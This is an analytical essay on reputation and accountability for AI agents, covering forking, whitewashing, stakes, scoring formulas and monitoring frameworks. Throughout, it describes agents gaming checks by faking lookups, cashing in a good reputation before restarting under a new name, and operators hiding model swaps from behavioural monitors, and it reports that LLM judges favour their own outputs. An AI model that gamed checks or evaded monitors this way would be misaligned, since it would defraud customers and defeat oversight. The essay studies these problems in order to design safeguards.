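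In another case, two firms run the same model under different instructions. One tells its agent to look up every address, and the other tells its agent to keep directory fees down. Weaknesses in the model itself, such as trouble with foreign postcodes, will probably affect both firms' work, so customers of one firm can learn about them from the other's record. But that record is a poor guide to whether the first firm's agent will skip lookups, because instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. Hu and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which assigning the model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

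A firm can also fork its agent. It copies cleaner-7, notes included, and both copies claim the record of 1,000 jobs. On the day of the split, the record predicts both equally well because they are identical. After that, they may start to behave differently as they serve different customers. The greater problem is that forking can encourage fraud. If one copy's fraud doesn't count against the other, a firm that makes a spare copy before each fraud always has an agent with a good reputation and loses almost nothing by cheating.

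Finally, the firm might sell the name cleaner-7, with its ratings and signing key, to a buyer who keeps the software but may care less about future business. Who buys the name depends on how well the market detects fraud. A clean name is worth (T − P) / (1 − δ(1 − d)) more than a marked one to a buyer who fakes every job until caught. That is 4.4 points for a patient buyer (δ = 0.95) facing a 90% detection rate. A patient buyer who works honestly gains 20.5 points from the same name, even with 5% false marks, and can easily outbid the cheat. If both buyers are impatient (δ = 0.6) and the detection rate is only 50%, the cheat can pay up to 5.7 points and the honest buyer only 4.65, so good names would tend to end up with cheats.

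In all four cases, the old record predicts conduct only as far as the causes of the old conduct are still in place.

### The argument that agents cannot ground a reputation

Hu and colleagues think that problems like these defeat the whole idea of reputation for agents built on language models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reputation works only if eight preconditions hold.
2. People meet these preconditions because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and can't be copied.
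3. Language-model agents have four features that break the preconditions.
4. A reputation score for such an agent is therefore systematically misleading, which is worse than being imprecise.
5. Governance should rely on constraints set in advance instead of ratings and punishments afterwards.

The four features are:

- Modular make-up. An agent consists of model weights, control software, instructions, tools, external memory and the current context, and its operator can swap each part separately.
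- Changeable persona. Training gives a model a character, but a prompt can replace it and long conversations can erode it.
- Detachable memory. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, and its operator can edit or wipe any notes it keeps outside them.
- Easy copying. An operator can start an identical instance in seconds.

The table shows which features are supposed to break each precondition.

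| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same over time | Modular make-up, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Modular make-up, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, modular make-up |
| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable persona, modular make-up |
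| Observability | Others see conduct or hear of it reliably | Changeable persona, modular make-up |
| Memory | The agent and the community remember past dealings | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | The rated party experiences a bad name as a cost | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing a cheat punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

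According to Hu and colleagues, existing schemes attach reputation to a container without checking its contents. ERC-8004, for example, ties an agent's identity to a blockchain wallet, so the operator can replace the software and keep the reputation. Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose personalities may not remember one another's actions. Legal scholars have proposed treating each personality as a responsible person, treating the personalities as symptoms, or holding the body responsible. Courts have moved between these views without settling on one.

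The premises about the four features are mostly empirical and are matters of degree. Operators replace models without notice, but a marketplace could require notice. Prompts change behaviour, but a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to keep its prompts steady. Hu and colleagues themselves accept that the reputation system RepuNet worked in simulations where agents kept persistent identities and stable configurations and nobody tried to manipulate the system. Whether an open market can come close enough to those conditions is an empirical question.

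The claim that reputation needs all eight preconditions, and that they depend on having a body, is more conceptual and harder to accept. The deterrence condition doesn't require a body or pain, since a firm that loses fees can satisfy it. The same pair doesn't have to meet repeatedly either, because indirect reciprocity works between parties who don't. Social learning is useful, but an agent could work out the penalty from a published rule without watching another agent suffer it.

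The premise about memory mixes the two kinds of claim. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent expresses regret but loses the lesson when its context is reset. This loss would matter less if the agent read its record and the exclusion rule before every job and acted on them, because it wouldn't need to remember the last punishment.

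Two of the seven objections that Hu and colleagues answer concern firms. The first is that companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people who can lose money, jobs or their liberty. The second is that customers can hold the operator accountable. They agree that this works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. But they expect the market to move toward longer chains of delegation, in which the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened, and toward agents that may have no owner, such as those that people abandon but leave running.

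Even by the reasoning in these two replies, reputation can work for the data-cleaning firm, because it has an identifiable owner who loses money when customers leave. The argument is much stronger against a reputation attached to a name alone than against one attached to a firm.

Hu and colleagues also answer other objections. They say reviews work in online marketplaces because goods don't change silently and manufacturers are liable for defects. This is not fully convincing, since eBay rated sellers, who could change suppliers without telling anyone. Hu and colleagues also argue that safer models don't solve the problem, because safety belongs to one configuration, which the operator can replace. Continual learning, they say, would give agents a better memory but make their behaviour less stable. They accept that human identity is fluid too, but point out that nobody can copy a person or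 secretly replace them with someone else. They reject the complaint that their comparison trivialises dissociative identity disorder, saying that they are comparing the problems of governance, not the suffering.

They recommend three constraints instead. Configuration binding ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change to these triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Real-time monitoring compares the agent's actions with a declared specification. Automated intervention restricts or stops an agent that departs from it. For the cleaning job, the system could refuse to mark an address as checked without an answer from the directory.

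If somebody can write such a rule beforehand, that is better than punishing the fraud afterwards. But a customer can't learn from the rules which of ten permitted cleaners does the best work. And even if a system resets an agent's reputation after each change, the agent still has a reputation between changes.

### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed five measures of how stable an agent's identity is:

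- Identifiability is the share of repeated copies, all started from the same prompt, that give the expected name and role when asked.
- Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps in a session that the agent answers correctly.
- Consistency is the share of pairs of differently worded but equivalent questions that get matching answers.
- Persistence is how little the agent's account of its identity and goals changes from one session to the next.
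- Recovery is how far corrective prompts bring the agent back after somebody has pushed it off course.

Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Identifiability was zero in all five, consistency was perfect in four, and continuity and persistence were perfect in three. Hu and colleagues cite the identifiability result as direct empirical support for their argument. Perrier and Bennett are more careful, writing that the result "does not mean a total lack of identity" and suggesting that a less strict test might give a different score.

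These measures also mainly cover what an agent reports about itself, while a customer wants to know how it does the job. An agent that forgets it is called cleaner-7 may still look up every address. In the experiments, agents with poor identifiability sometimes planned well, and two memory setups with the same perfect persistence score led to plans of very different quality. The persistence formula also divides each change by the largest change observed, so an agent tested in only two sessions can score almost zero because of a trivial difference.

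Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to measuring conduct. They distinguish what an agent can recall from what is in the model's context when it chooses an action. Suppose cleaner-7 is instructed to clean addresses, look up each one and keep the file private. An auditor divides its log into stretches of several steps. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which each instruction was in the model's context at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all three were there at the same step, so it can't exceed weak persistence.

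An agent with weak persistence of 0.9 and strong persistence of 0.4 may recite the lookup rule perfectly when asked, yet skip addresses because the rule was missing from its context when it made the choice. This could help explain a failure that looks like a deliberate shortcut. An auditor would need a log of the model's context at every step to compute the scores, and that log would be long and reveal a lot about customers. A high score also doesn't show that the agent obeyed its instructions, and an agent can be consistently dishonest.

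When an agent is replaced overnight with a new version, a more direct test is to give both versions the same sample of jobs and compare the results. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) ran somewhat similar tests on six dated model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It measured how each model's checking of a teammate depended on the teammate's record, using the same model without memory of earlier games as a baseline. It concludes that developers can measure such tendencies before deployment. Tests like this could partly replace a record that an update has made obsolete, although this one measures how readily an agent trusts others rather than whether others should trust it.

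### Attaching the record to the principal

Replacing the model matters less if the record belongs to the data-cleaning firm. The firm chooses the model and collects the fees, so it has a reason to test a cheaper model before using it. The firm also can't protect itself by forking the agent, because marks against either copy count against the firm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI's actions and a human principal "thin" identity, and argues that the law needs this link to hold people accountable. Thin identity resembles the legal approach to dissociative identity disorder that holds the body responsible regardless of which personality acted.

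A reputation attached to a firm hides differences among its agents. Suppose a firm runs 50 agents that do equal numbers of jobs. If 49 of them botch 1% of their jobs and the other fakes half of its jobs, the firm's overall failure rate is about 2%, so a customer who gets the bad agent has had no warning. A buyer can also acquire a firm's record by taking over the company.

A principal may not fully control its agents, as when the cleaning agent learns to pass the format check without doing the work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that governance also needs "thick" identity, which distinguishes the agents themselves. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. They predict that the AIs controlling an A-corp would have a strong incentive to share control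 only with AIs that have the same goals, so the A-corp could keep a stable character and have something to lose even as the models running it changed. This prediction assumes that AIs that controlled property would care about keeping it.

A principal's record doesn't help customers who can't find out who the principal is. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) contrasts a conventional business, which may face lawsuits and lasting damage to its name, with an agent that anyone can register without permission. Whoever controls that agent can abandon it and start another relatively easily. The record is therefore useful only to the extent that it is reliably linked to a principal that is hard to replace.

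### Attaching the record to a version

A customer who worries that a provider will change an agent's software without notice would prefer a separate record for each version. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when the software changes, earlier evidence should expire and the agent should have to prove itself again. Customers would then know that a failure rate came from the software the agent currently runs, provided that attested hardware or other evidence shows which software that is.

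The drawback is that every update erases a good record. To be 95% confident that a new version fails at fewer than 2% of its jobs, a customer would need to see about 149 jobs in a row without a failure (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). A firm that does 100 jobs a month and updates its agent monthly will never reach that number with any one version, so it may put off useful repairs to protect its record.

Resets also weaken deterrence, because an agent that expects a reset has less to lose from a bad mark. If each round has a probability u of an update that wipes good and bad records alike, the discount factor in the deterrence condition falls from δ to δ(1 − u). With a detection rate of 0.9, a false-mark rate of 5% and an update every ten rounds on average, the patient agent's expected loss from a breach falls from 16.6 points to 7.7, which is still enough to deter it. The impatient agent's expected loss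 falls from 2.37 points to about 1.9, which is too little to keep it from cheating.

That calculation assumes that updates arrive at random. A firm that can choose the timing will update its agent as soon as the agent gets a bad mark, and changing a comma in the instructions might be enough to clear the record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a "granularity problem" with configuration binding, and deciding how small a change should count is clearly part of it. A registry could let good evidence expire with the version but keep bad marks until a new version passes a test on the kind of job the old one failed. The firm would then have to repair the fault to clear the record.

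Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose recording the version and the principal together. Their framework is called ABCD after its four layers:

- Algorithmic fingerprint: a hash of the model's weights, with its version and settings.
- Behavioural fingerprint: measurements over a period, such as response times and the share of requests the agent refuses.
- Cryptographic identity: a unique identifier derived from the agent's public key.
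- Delegation: a signed record of who owns the agent, what they allow it to do and for how long.

This resolves some of the hard cases. Agents that run the same model at two firms share a weights hash, which identifies only the release, but they have different keys and owners. An outsider who copies cleaner-7's weights can't sign as cleaner-7 without its private key, though the firm can still give that key to a second copy. A sale is visible if the parties register the new owner, but not if the seller hands over the key without registering the change.

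Overnight replacement is harder to detect. A hash of the agent's weights goes onto a blockchain at registration, but customers can't check later that the running model still matches it, because the firm doesn't disclose the weights. Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their design to keep it widely compatible, so they rely on changes in behaviour to detect a replacement. In their example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. They allow a difference of up to three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds therefore raises an alarm, but one of 230 would not.

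Ramil and colleagues prove that their check detects any replacement that pushes at least one monitored measurement past its limit. The proof does not establish whether a dishonest replacement would do so, which is what a customer most wants to know. A cleaning agent that skips lookups would probably finish sooner, but its operator could add a delay to hide this.

Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more kinds of behaviour, which makes cheating harder to hide but also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent measurements each follow a normal distribution, at least one will fall outside its three-standard-deviation limits about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9973²⁰), even when the agent hasn't changed. The paper gives a worked example but no experiments, so it is unclear how often real replacements would trigger an alarm. Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that the delegation layer can show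 who is liable but can't recover more than any money they locked up in advance.

### Attaching the record to a model family

A shared record for all agents that run on related models would let customers discover faults much faster. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most of the agents listed in 2025 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If 10,000 copies of a model each do one job, a fault that spoils one job in 100 will appear about 100 times in the pooled record, although no single copy's record could reveal the pattern. Pooling also gives the model's developer a reason to fix the fault.

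Attaching a bad mark to a model would do little to deter the firms that run copies of it. If the mark counts equally against 1,000 firms that use the model, a cheating firm bears a thousandth of the damage. For an impatient firm, that is an expected loss of about 0.002 points, compared with a gain of 2. The other 999 firms bear the rest, including careful firms whose instructions would have prevented the fraud. Customers would also struggle to boycott a model family when there are only three major ones.

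A shared reputation might influence the agents directly. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Douglas and others in which changing what an agent regarded as itself, for example from a single instance to the model's weights, altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. An agent that regarded every copy as itself might therefore care about harm to the model family's reputation. This is speculative, and an operator's instructions could override that concern.

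The sample log entries shown earlier name the agent, its version, its model and its principal. A registry can therefore file the same failure under all four and compare the records. If ten firms run Model M and only one firm's agents stop after 40 lookups, the cause is probably that firm's instructions, and only that firm should get a bad mark. If the agents of all ten firms stop early, customers should be wary of the model. A new firm that runs Model M would then start with a warning about its model but no bad mark of its own.

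## What it costs an agent to drop a bad name

A bad mark does the data-cleaning firm little harm if the firm can register a new company and a new agent, cleaner-8, the next morning. Whitewashing means abandoning a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists it among the main threats to open networks, where a name may be just a cryptographic key and so almost free to create.

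### The price of a new name

Suppose that returning under a new name costs K points, and customers treat the new name as clean. A marked agent can either pay K or live with the mark. If K is less than the loss from exclusion, it will pay, so a mark costs it only K. The deterrence condition then becomes

T − R ≤ δ(d − ε)K

With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-mark rate of 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.81K for the patient agent (δ = 0.95). The gain from cheating is 2, so K must be at least about 2.5 points to deter cheating. For the impatient agent (δ = 0.6), K must be at least about 3.9 points. If K is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so even a perfect log doesn't deter cheating.

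A K of 2.5 is far below the 20.5 points a clean name is worth to the patient agent under permanent exclusion. Honest agents benefit from the lower figure because they can re-enter after a false mark. A patient honest agent that gives up 2.5 points to enter, and again after each false mark, keeps about 55 of the 60 points it would earn if it were never falsely marked. Under permanent exclusion, it would keep 40.5.

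In existing registries, K is probably much too low. Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004 by paying only the blockchain's transaction fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that by 13 May 2026, 446 batch transactions on Ethereum had created 15,607 agent identities, nearly half of the total there, including 182 in a single transaction. Batches alone are not evidence of whitewashing, since some platforms register names for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received. But a cheat could use the same method to stock up on spare names.

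### Why newcomers pay for other agents' cheating

If customers can't tell a new supplier from a returning cheat, they have to treat both the same way. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much honest newcomers lose as a result.

In the model, strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the full history of each name, but changing names is free. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

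If names were permanent, players could trust every newcomer and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat would return as a trusted newcomer. Players could instead all stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats. But, as with contagion, one mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone, and Friedman and Resnick expected that somebody would cheat just for fun.

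A more robust convention is "paying your dues". Established players with clean records cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway to earn a clean record. A player that cheats and then changes its name is treated as a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 points in its first round and on average recovers half of that later by cheating newcomers itself. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players that leave each round. This is about 5% below full cooperation when a tenth leave and 11% below when a fifth leave.

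Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers give up points to established players. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new name. Transferring points from newcomers to established players wastes the fewest points in creating this gap. Making newcomers start with small jobs also creates it, but the points they miss out on go to no one.

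In the cleaning example, if a new agent has to do its first job unpaid, it gets 0 points instead of 3. K is then 3, which is enough to deter the patient agent. The customer gets 5 points instead of 3, so the two together lose only 1 point. If the agent instead starts with a job a tenth of the normal size, each side earns 0.3 points. K is then 2.7, which is also enough, but the two together lose 5.4 points. That loss is smaller if the customer can send the rest of the work to an established supplier. Small first jobs also protect the customer, who has less to lose if the newcomer cheats.

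Later work on file-sharing networks looked for ways to treat newcomers less harshly. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving them the highest starting reputation at which the gain from re-entering is still smaller than the cost of changing names. For example, if registering a new cleaning agent already costs 1 point, the agent needs to lose only another 1.5 on its first jobs. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) cites a finding by Feldman and colleagues that networks should punish newcomers only if turnover is high. *Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) proposes periodically adjusting newcomers' starting reputation to the amount of whitewashing. This requires estimating how many newcomers are returning cheats, which is hard because a successful whitewasher looks like any other newcomer.

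### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick preferred to let people commit to a single name without revealing who they are. An intermediary would issue each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" name for a given market. Participants would distrust anyone without such a name, so honest people would choose to get one, and others could trust them from the start.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an analogy to carbon paper. An applicant seals a letter containing the chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to others as a certificate.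 Encryption software can do the same electronically.

Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, argue that unaccountable behaviour online usually comes from disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one virtual identity.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because a firm can copy an agent as often as it likes. If each company were allowed one name, an owner could get another by founding a second company, and even with a limit of one per person, the owner could borrow an employee's identity. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that identities can be borrowed, but expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. False marks also do more damage when nobody can replace their name, so the market would need some way of forgiving them.

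The intermediary also has to decide how large a market one name should cover. If it covers all online services, a cheat can't escape a bad record by moving from data cleaning to bookkeeping. But a single name lets strangers connect activities that an honest person might want to keep separate.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In the cleaning example, cheating gains 2 points whatever the agent's reputation. In a real market, an agent with a good name would get larger jobs and might handle its customers' money, so it could steal more. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can build a reputation, exploit it once and start again.

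In the model, a reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how well customers rate the agent. The maturity, m, is how much evidence supports the rating, with recent evidence counting most. An agent with perfect ratings from three jobs has a high level but low maturity. Together, the two numbers determine demand, v(F, m), the amount of business customers give the agent. Demand grows with both, and the same improvement in rating adds more business when maturity is higher.

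In each round, the agent has two options:

- Honest work. The agent earns a fee f on each unit of business and chooses how much to spend on quality. Better work raises its level, and continued business affects its maturity.
- Extraction. The agent takes a share θ of the business entrusted to it, pays a restart cost K, and begins the next round with a low level and little maturity.

Let V be the most that the agent can earn from a given position onwards, and c the cost of the quality it chooses. It works honestly if

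θv − K + δV(restart) ≤ fv − c + δV(next)

where "next" is its position after a round of honest work. A better reputation raises both sides. It increases what the agent can take now, θv, but also the present and future fees it would lose by cheating.

The comparison is simplest when reputations change so slowly that demand stays almost constant. An honest agent then earns fv in every round, which is worth fv/(1 − δ) in total. It spends almost nothing on quality, since quality barely affects its reputation. The condition becomes

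θv − K + δV(restart) ≤ fv/(1 − δ)

If θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), each extra unit of business adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of honest work, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If θ is smaller, a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

In the paper's main numerical example, a cheat can take 70% of the business it handles, while an honest agent earns a 6% fee. Demand is √(Fm), with a maximum of 1. Restarting costs 0.05, and a new name starts with a level F and a maturity m of 0.01 each. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a unit of business is worth 1.2 in present and future fees to an honest agent but only 0.7 to a cheat, so agents with better reputations have more reason to be honest.

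At δ = 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6, so the condition holds only up to a demand of about 0.45. An agent whose level and maturity are both 0.4 will work honestly, because it could take less extra than it would lose by restarting. Once both reach 0.5, it will take the money and start again, so customers who relied on its good record would be trusting it just as it became willing to cheat them.

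The paper also solves the full model numerically for reputations that change at different speeds. The simple condition is accurate when each round replaces 0.1% of the old reputation, and less accurate as that share rises to 20%. Temptation can then rise with reputation in some positions and fall in others. More patient agents generally have fewer positions in which they gain by cheating.

Cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations if the agent has to restart under a new name than if it can keep its old name with a lower score. If it keeps its name and each round replaces 1% of the old score, one fraud lowers a perfect score only to 0.99. A registry that averages one fraud with a thousand good jobs may therefore deter cheating less than one that drives cheats to change their names.

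These results come from theory, and the numbers are illustrative. Every fraud in the model damages the agent's reputation, so a market that misses some frauds would be easier to exploit. The model's customers are also naive, since they entrust more business to an agent with a better reputation even when it is about to cheat them. Customers who understood the danger could limit how much they entrust to any one agent. In the example with δ = 0.9, keeping an agent's total business below 0.45 would keep it honest. Tomašev and colleagues propose interfering less with agents as their reputations improve, which would be risky in such a market.

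### Who pays for each remedy

The table compares five ways to make whitewashing less attractive.

| Remedy | What a returning cheat loses | What honest participants bear |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Another fee | A fee on entry, and another if a false mark forces them to start again |
| Probation with small jobs | Income during another probation | Lower income at first, and less choice for customers |
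| Stake | The deposit | Money tied up, which they lose if a verdict is wrong |
| Verified principal | The principal's good name | Paperwork and loss of privacy |
| Legal liability | Damages | Insurance, and the customer's cost of bringing a claim |

Entry fees are hardest on participants with little money or few jobs. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a rich player cares only a hundredth as much about a given sum as a poor one. If a tenth of players leave each round, a fee that deters the rich player has to be about 111 times what a poor player gains by cheating once. The poor player can expect to earn only about 10 times that gain over its career, so it won't join. Sharing the fees among existing participants would return the money on average, but those who leave early would not get all of theirs back.

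A fixed fee also becomes less effective as jobs get larger. If the cleaning agent could gain 20 points by cheating on one large job, K would have to be about 25, which could be more than an honest newcomer expects to earn from several small jobs.

Newcomers need enough time to get through probation, but they don't need money. Probation benefits established suppliers, who face less competition while newcomers prove themselves. If each version of an agent had its own record, firms that update often would keep returning to probation.

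A stake is money that an agent or its principal deposits and forfeits if a breach is established. It can grow with the size of the job, and honest agents get it back. In the model's example with δ = 0.9, suppose keeping money on deposit costs the agent 3% of the sum per round. If reputations change slowly, a stake of about 8% of the business an agent handles is enough to keep even the best-rated agent honest. That stake costs the agent about 4% of its fees, while a 30% stake would cost it 15%.

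Stakes can also make honest agents do worse work. *Tempting the Agent* proves that if agents always remain honest, a higher stake never increases the quality they choose and may reduce it. The stake makes each unit of business less profitable, so agents have less reason to spend money on attracting more. The paper recommends the lowest stake that still deters dishonesty. Paying agents interest on the stake would also help.

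A large stake can cost an honest agent more than it costs a cheat, because the cheat forfeits it once while the honest agent pays to tie up the money in every round. At δ = 0.95 and a cost of 7.5% of the stake per round, the honest agent's total cost is 1.5 times the stake. Raising the stake can then make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. When reputations change slowly, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the stake costs less than the fee brings in. The paper leaves open what happens with larger stakes.

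Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit needs an authority to decide when a participant forfeits it, while an entry fee does not. For AI agents, that authority would have to read the logs and might blame the wrong agent. If it wrongly blamed an honest agent on 5% of jobs, that agent would lose its deposit about once every 20 jobs.

Verifying principals places little burden on established companies, because they already have legal identities and reputations to protect. It is harder on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as members of online support groups for people with AIDS, one of Friedman and Resnick's examples. Verification also has to connect the principal to the agent. Ramil and colleagues list an owner who denies responsibility for an agent's actions as a threat to their system. The signed delegation in their framework should make such a denial harder.

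Legal liability places the smallest initial burden on honest newcomers and can grow with the harm done, but it works only if the victim can find the agent's owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent by planting a "canary", a recognisable piece of content, where the agent will read it. A company that hosts the agent's model could then search its records for the canary and identify the customer. An owner who runs the model privately would leave no such record.

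Even successfully tracing an agent to its owner won't help the retailer much if the job is too small to justify a lawsuit. In that case, a discounted first job or a small deposit is a better deterrent. If the retailer wants an agent to handle its payroll, it should also insist on an owner it can find and sue, with enough money to cover the loss.

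## How reports become a score, and how scores are faked

A bad name that is hard to drop deters cheating only if customers report what they found and later customers see those reports. A purchasing agent won't read a thousand reports before hiring a cleaner for a job worth a few dollars, so most reputation systems condense the reports into a score. A cheat can exploit this by keeping its name and faking reports as well as jobs.

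### From reports to a number

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a common formula, the beta score, in 2002:

score = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

The formula treats every agent as if it had started with one good report and one bad one, so a newcomer with no reports gets 1/2, or 0.50. A cleaner with 8 good reports out of 10 gets 9/12, or 0.75, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 81/102, or 0.79. Both have satisfied four customers in five, but the second score is closer to 0.80 because it is based on more reports. If all success rates are equally likely before any reports arrive, the score is the chance that the next job will go well.

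The score alone can still mislead. A cleaner with three good reports out of three gets 0.80, slightly more than one with 80 good reports out of 100. Cairn, a service on which agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use, corrects for this. As *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* explains, it calculates a confidence of n/(n + 3), where n is the number of reports, and pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. The cleaner with three reports then gets 0.65, and the one with 100 stays at 0.79. One terrible report about a newcomer lowers its score only to 0.46.

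Many systems give old reports less weight because the firm may have since replaced the software they describe. In Cairn, a report counts half as much after three days and a quarter as much after six. That suits web services, which can break or recover overnight, but it would work badly for cleaning agents. A supplier that did one perfect job a day would never score above 0.72, because its old reports would lose weight as fast as new ones arrived. A cheat with 20 bad reports and no good ones would start at about 0.10, but after a month without work it would be back at almost 0.50 and look like a newcomer, without having paid for a new name.

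The beta score counts all raters equally. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters who are in good standing. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others, in proportion to how well they have served it. A participant's standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the participant that gave it. This definition is circular, but a computer can resolve it by starting everyone with equal standing and repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

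Suppose A splits its trust equally between B and C, B gives all of its trust to C, and C gives all of its trust to A. Their standings settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so C's opinion counts twice as much as B's. Weighting opinions this way assumes that good suppliers are also honest raters, but a firm that cleans data well may still want to underrate its rivals.

### Why a customer would report honestly

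A customer that reports on a supplier helps its own competitors choose better. Jurca and Faltings point out that honest praise also disadvantages the customer in other ways, since it can increase demand for a supplier the customer wants to hire again and slightly lowers the customer's own standing relative to others. A false complaint can reduce that demand and slightly raises the customer's relative standing.

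Their solution, from 2003, is to pay for reports. Brokers sell reputation information and buy reports in a special currency that agents can't exchange for anything else. A broker pays for a report only if it matches the next report about the same supplier. Agents that often lie earn less, so they eventually run out of the currency and can't buy reputation information.

This works only if suppliers tend to behave the same way from one job to the next. In the simulations, which used the same payoffs as the cleaning example, an agent that had just cheated would cheat again 60% of the time, so a customer that complained honestly could expect the next report to agree. A tenth of the agents always lied in their reports and another tenth lied half the time, and both groups ran out of money. In theory, honest reporting is profitable as long as fewer than half of all reports are false.

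The payments encourage false praise if a cleaner fails at random on one job in ten. A customer that received a bad file expects the next customer to receive a good one, so an honest complaint has a 10% chance of earning payment, compared with 90% for false praise.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this by paying raters for how well their reports predict another rater's report, instead of for agreement. In its example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A customer has a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. The chance that the next customer has a good experience is 71% after a good experience and 54% after a bad one.

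The system calculates these probabilities from each report, then pays the rater the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what the next customer reports. The table shows the payments to a customer that had a bad experience.

| | Next report is good (54%) | Next report is bad (46%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly reports "bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Falsely reports "good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

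The customer does better by reporting honestly, even though the next report will probably disagree with its own. The system can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive, and it can multiply them to outweigh a rater's reasons to lie. If a retailer gains 1 point from false praise, the payments must be about 15 times larger than those in the table.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this scheme, but so is always reporting "good". If all raters do this, each gets −0.34, which is better than the average of about −0.63 for honest reporting. Raters that can coordinate therefore have a reason to stop reporting anything useful.

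The scheme also becomes weaker as a supplier becomes better known. If customers are already 99% sure that a cleaner is of the good type, one bad file barely changes what they expect the next customer to find. Honest reporting then earns less than a hundredth of the extra payment it earns in the example. Jurca and Faltings proved that if a supplier's conduct doesn't depend on its past actions and raters know its failure rate, no payment based on later reports can make honest reporting profitable. Miller and colleagues add that a seller could disrupt their scheme by deliberately varying its quality over time.

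Miller and colleagues designed their method for reports that nobody can check against independent facts. For some jobs, logs can supply those facts. If an auditor rechecks one in 20 of these jobs, a penalty of more than 20 times the gain from lying is enough to deter false reports about them. Auditing doesn't require raters to predict one another, but it works only if the supplier couldn't have invented the log.

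### When the rater is an AI model

Customers' agents will often do the rating, and a language model may be a biased judge of other models' work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, this preference became stronger.

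The bias extends to similar models. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

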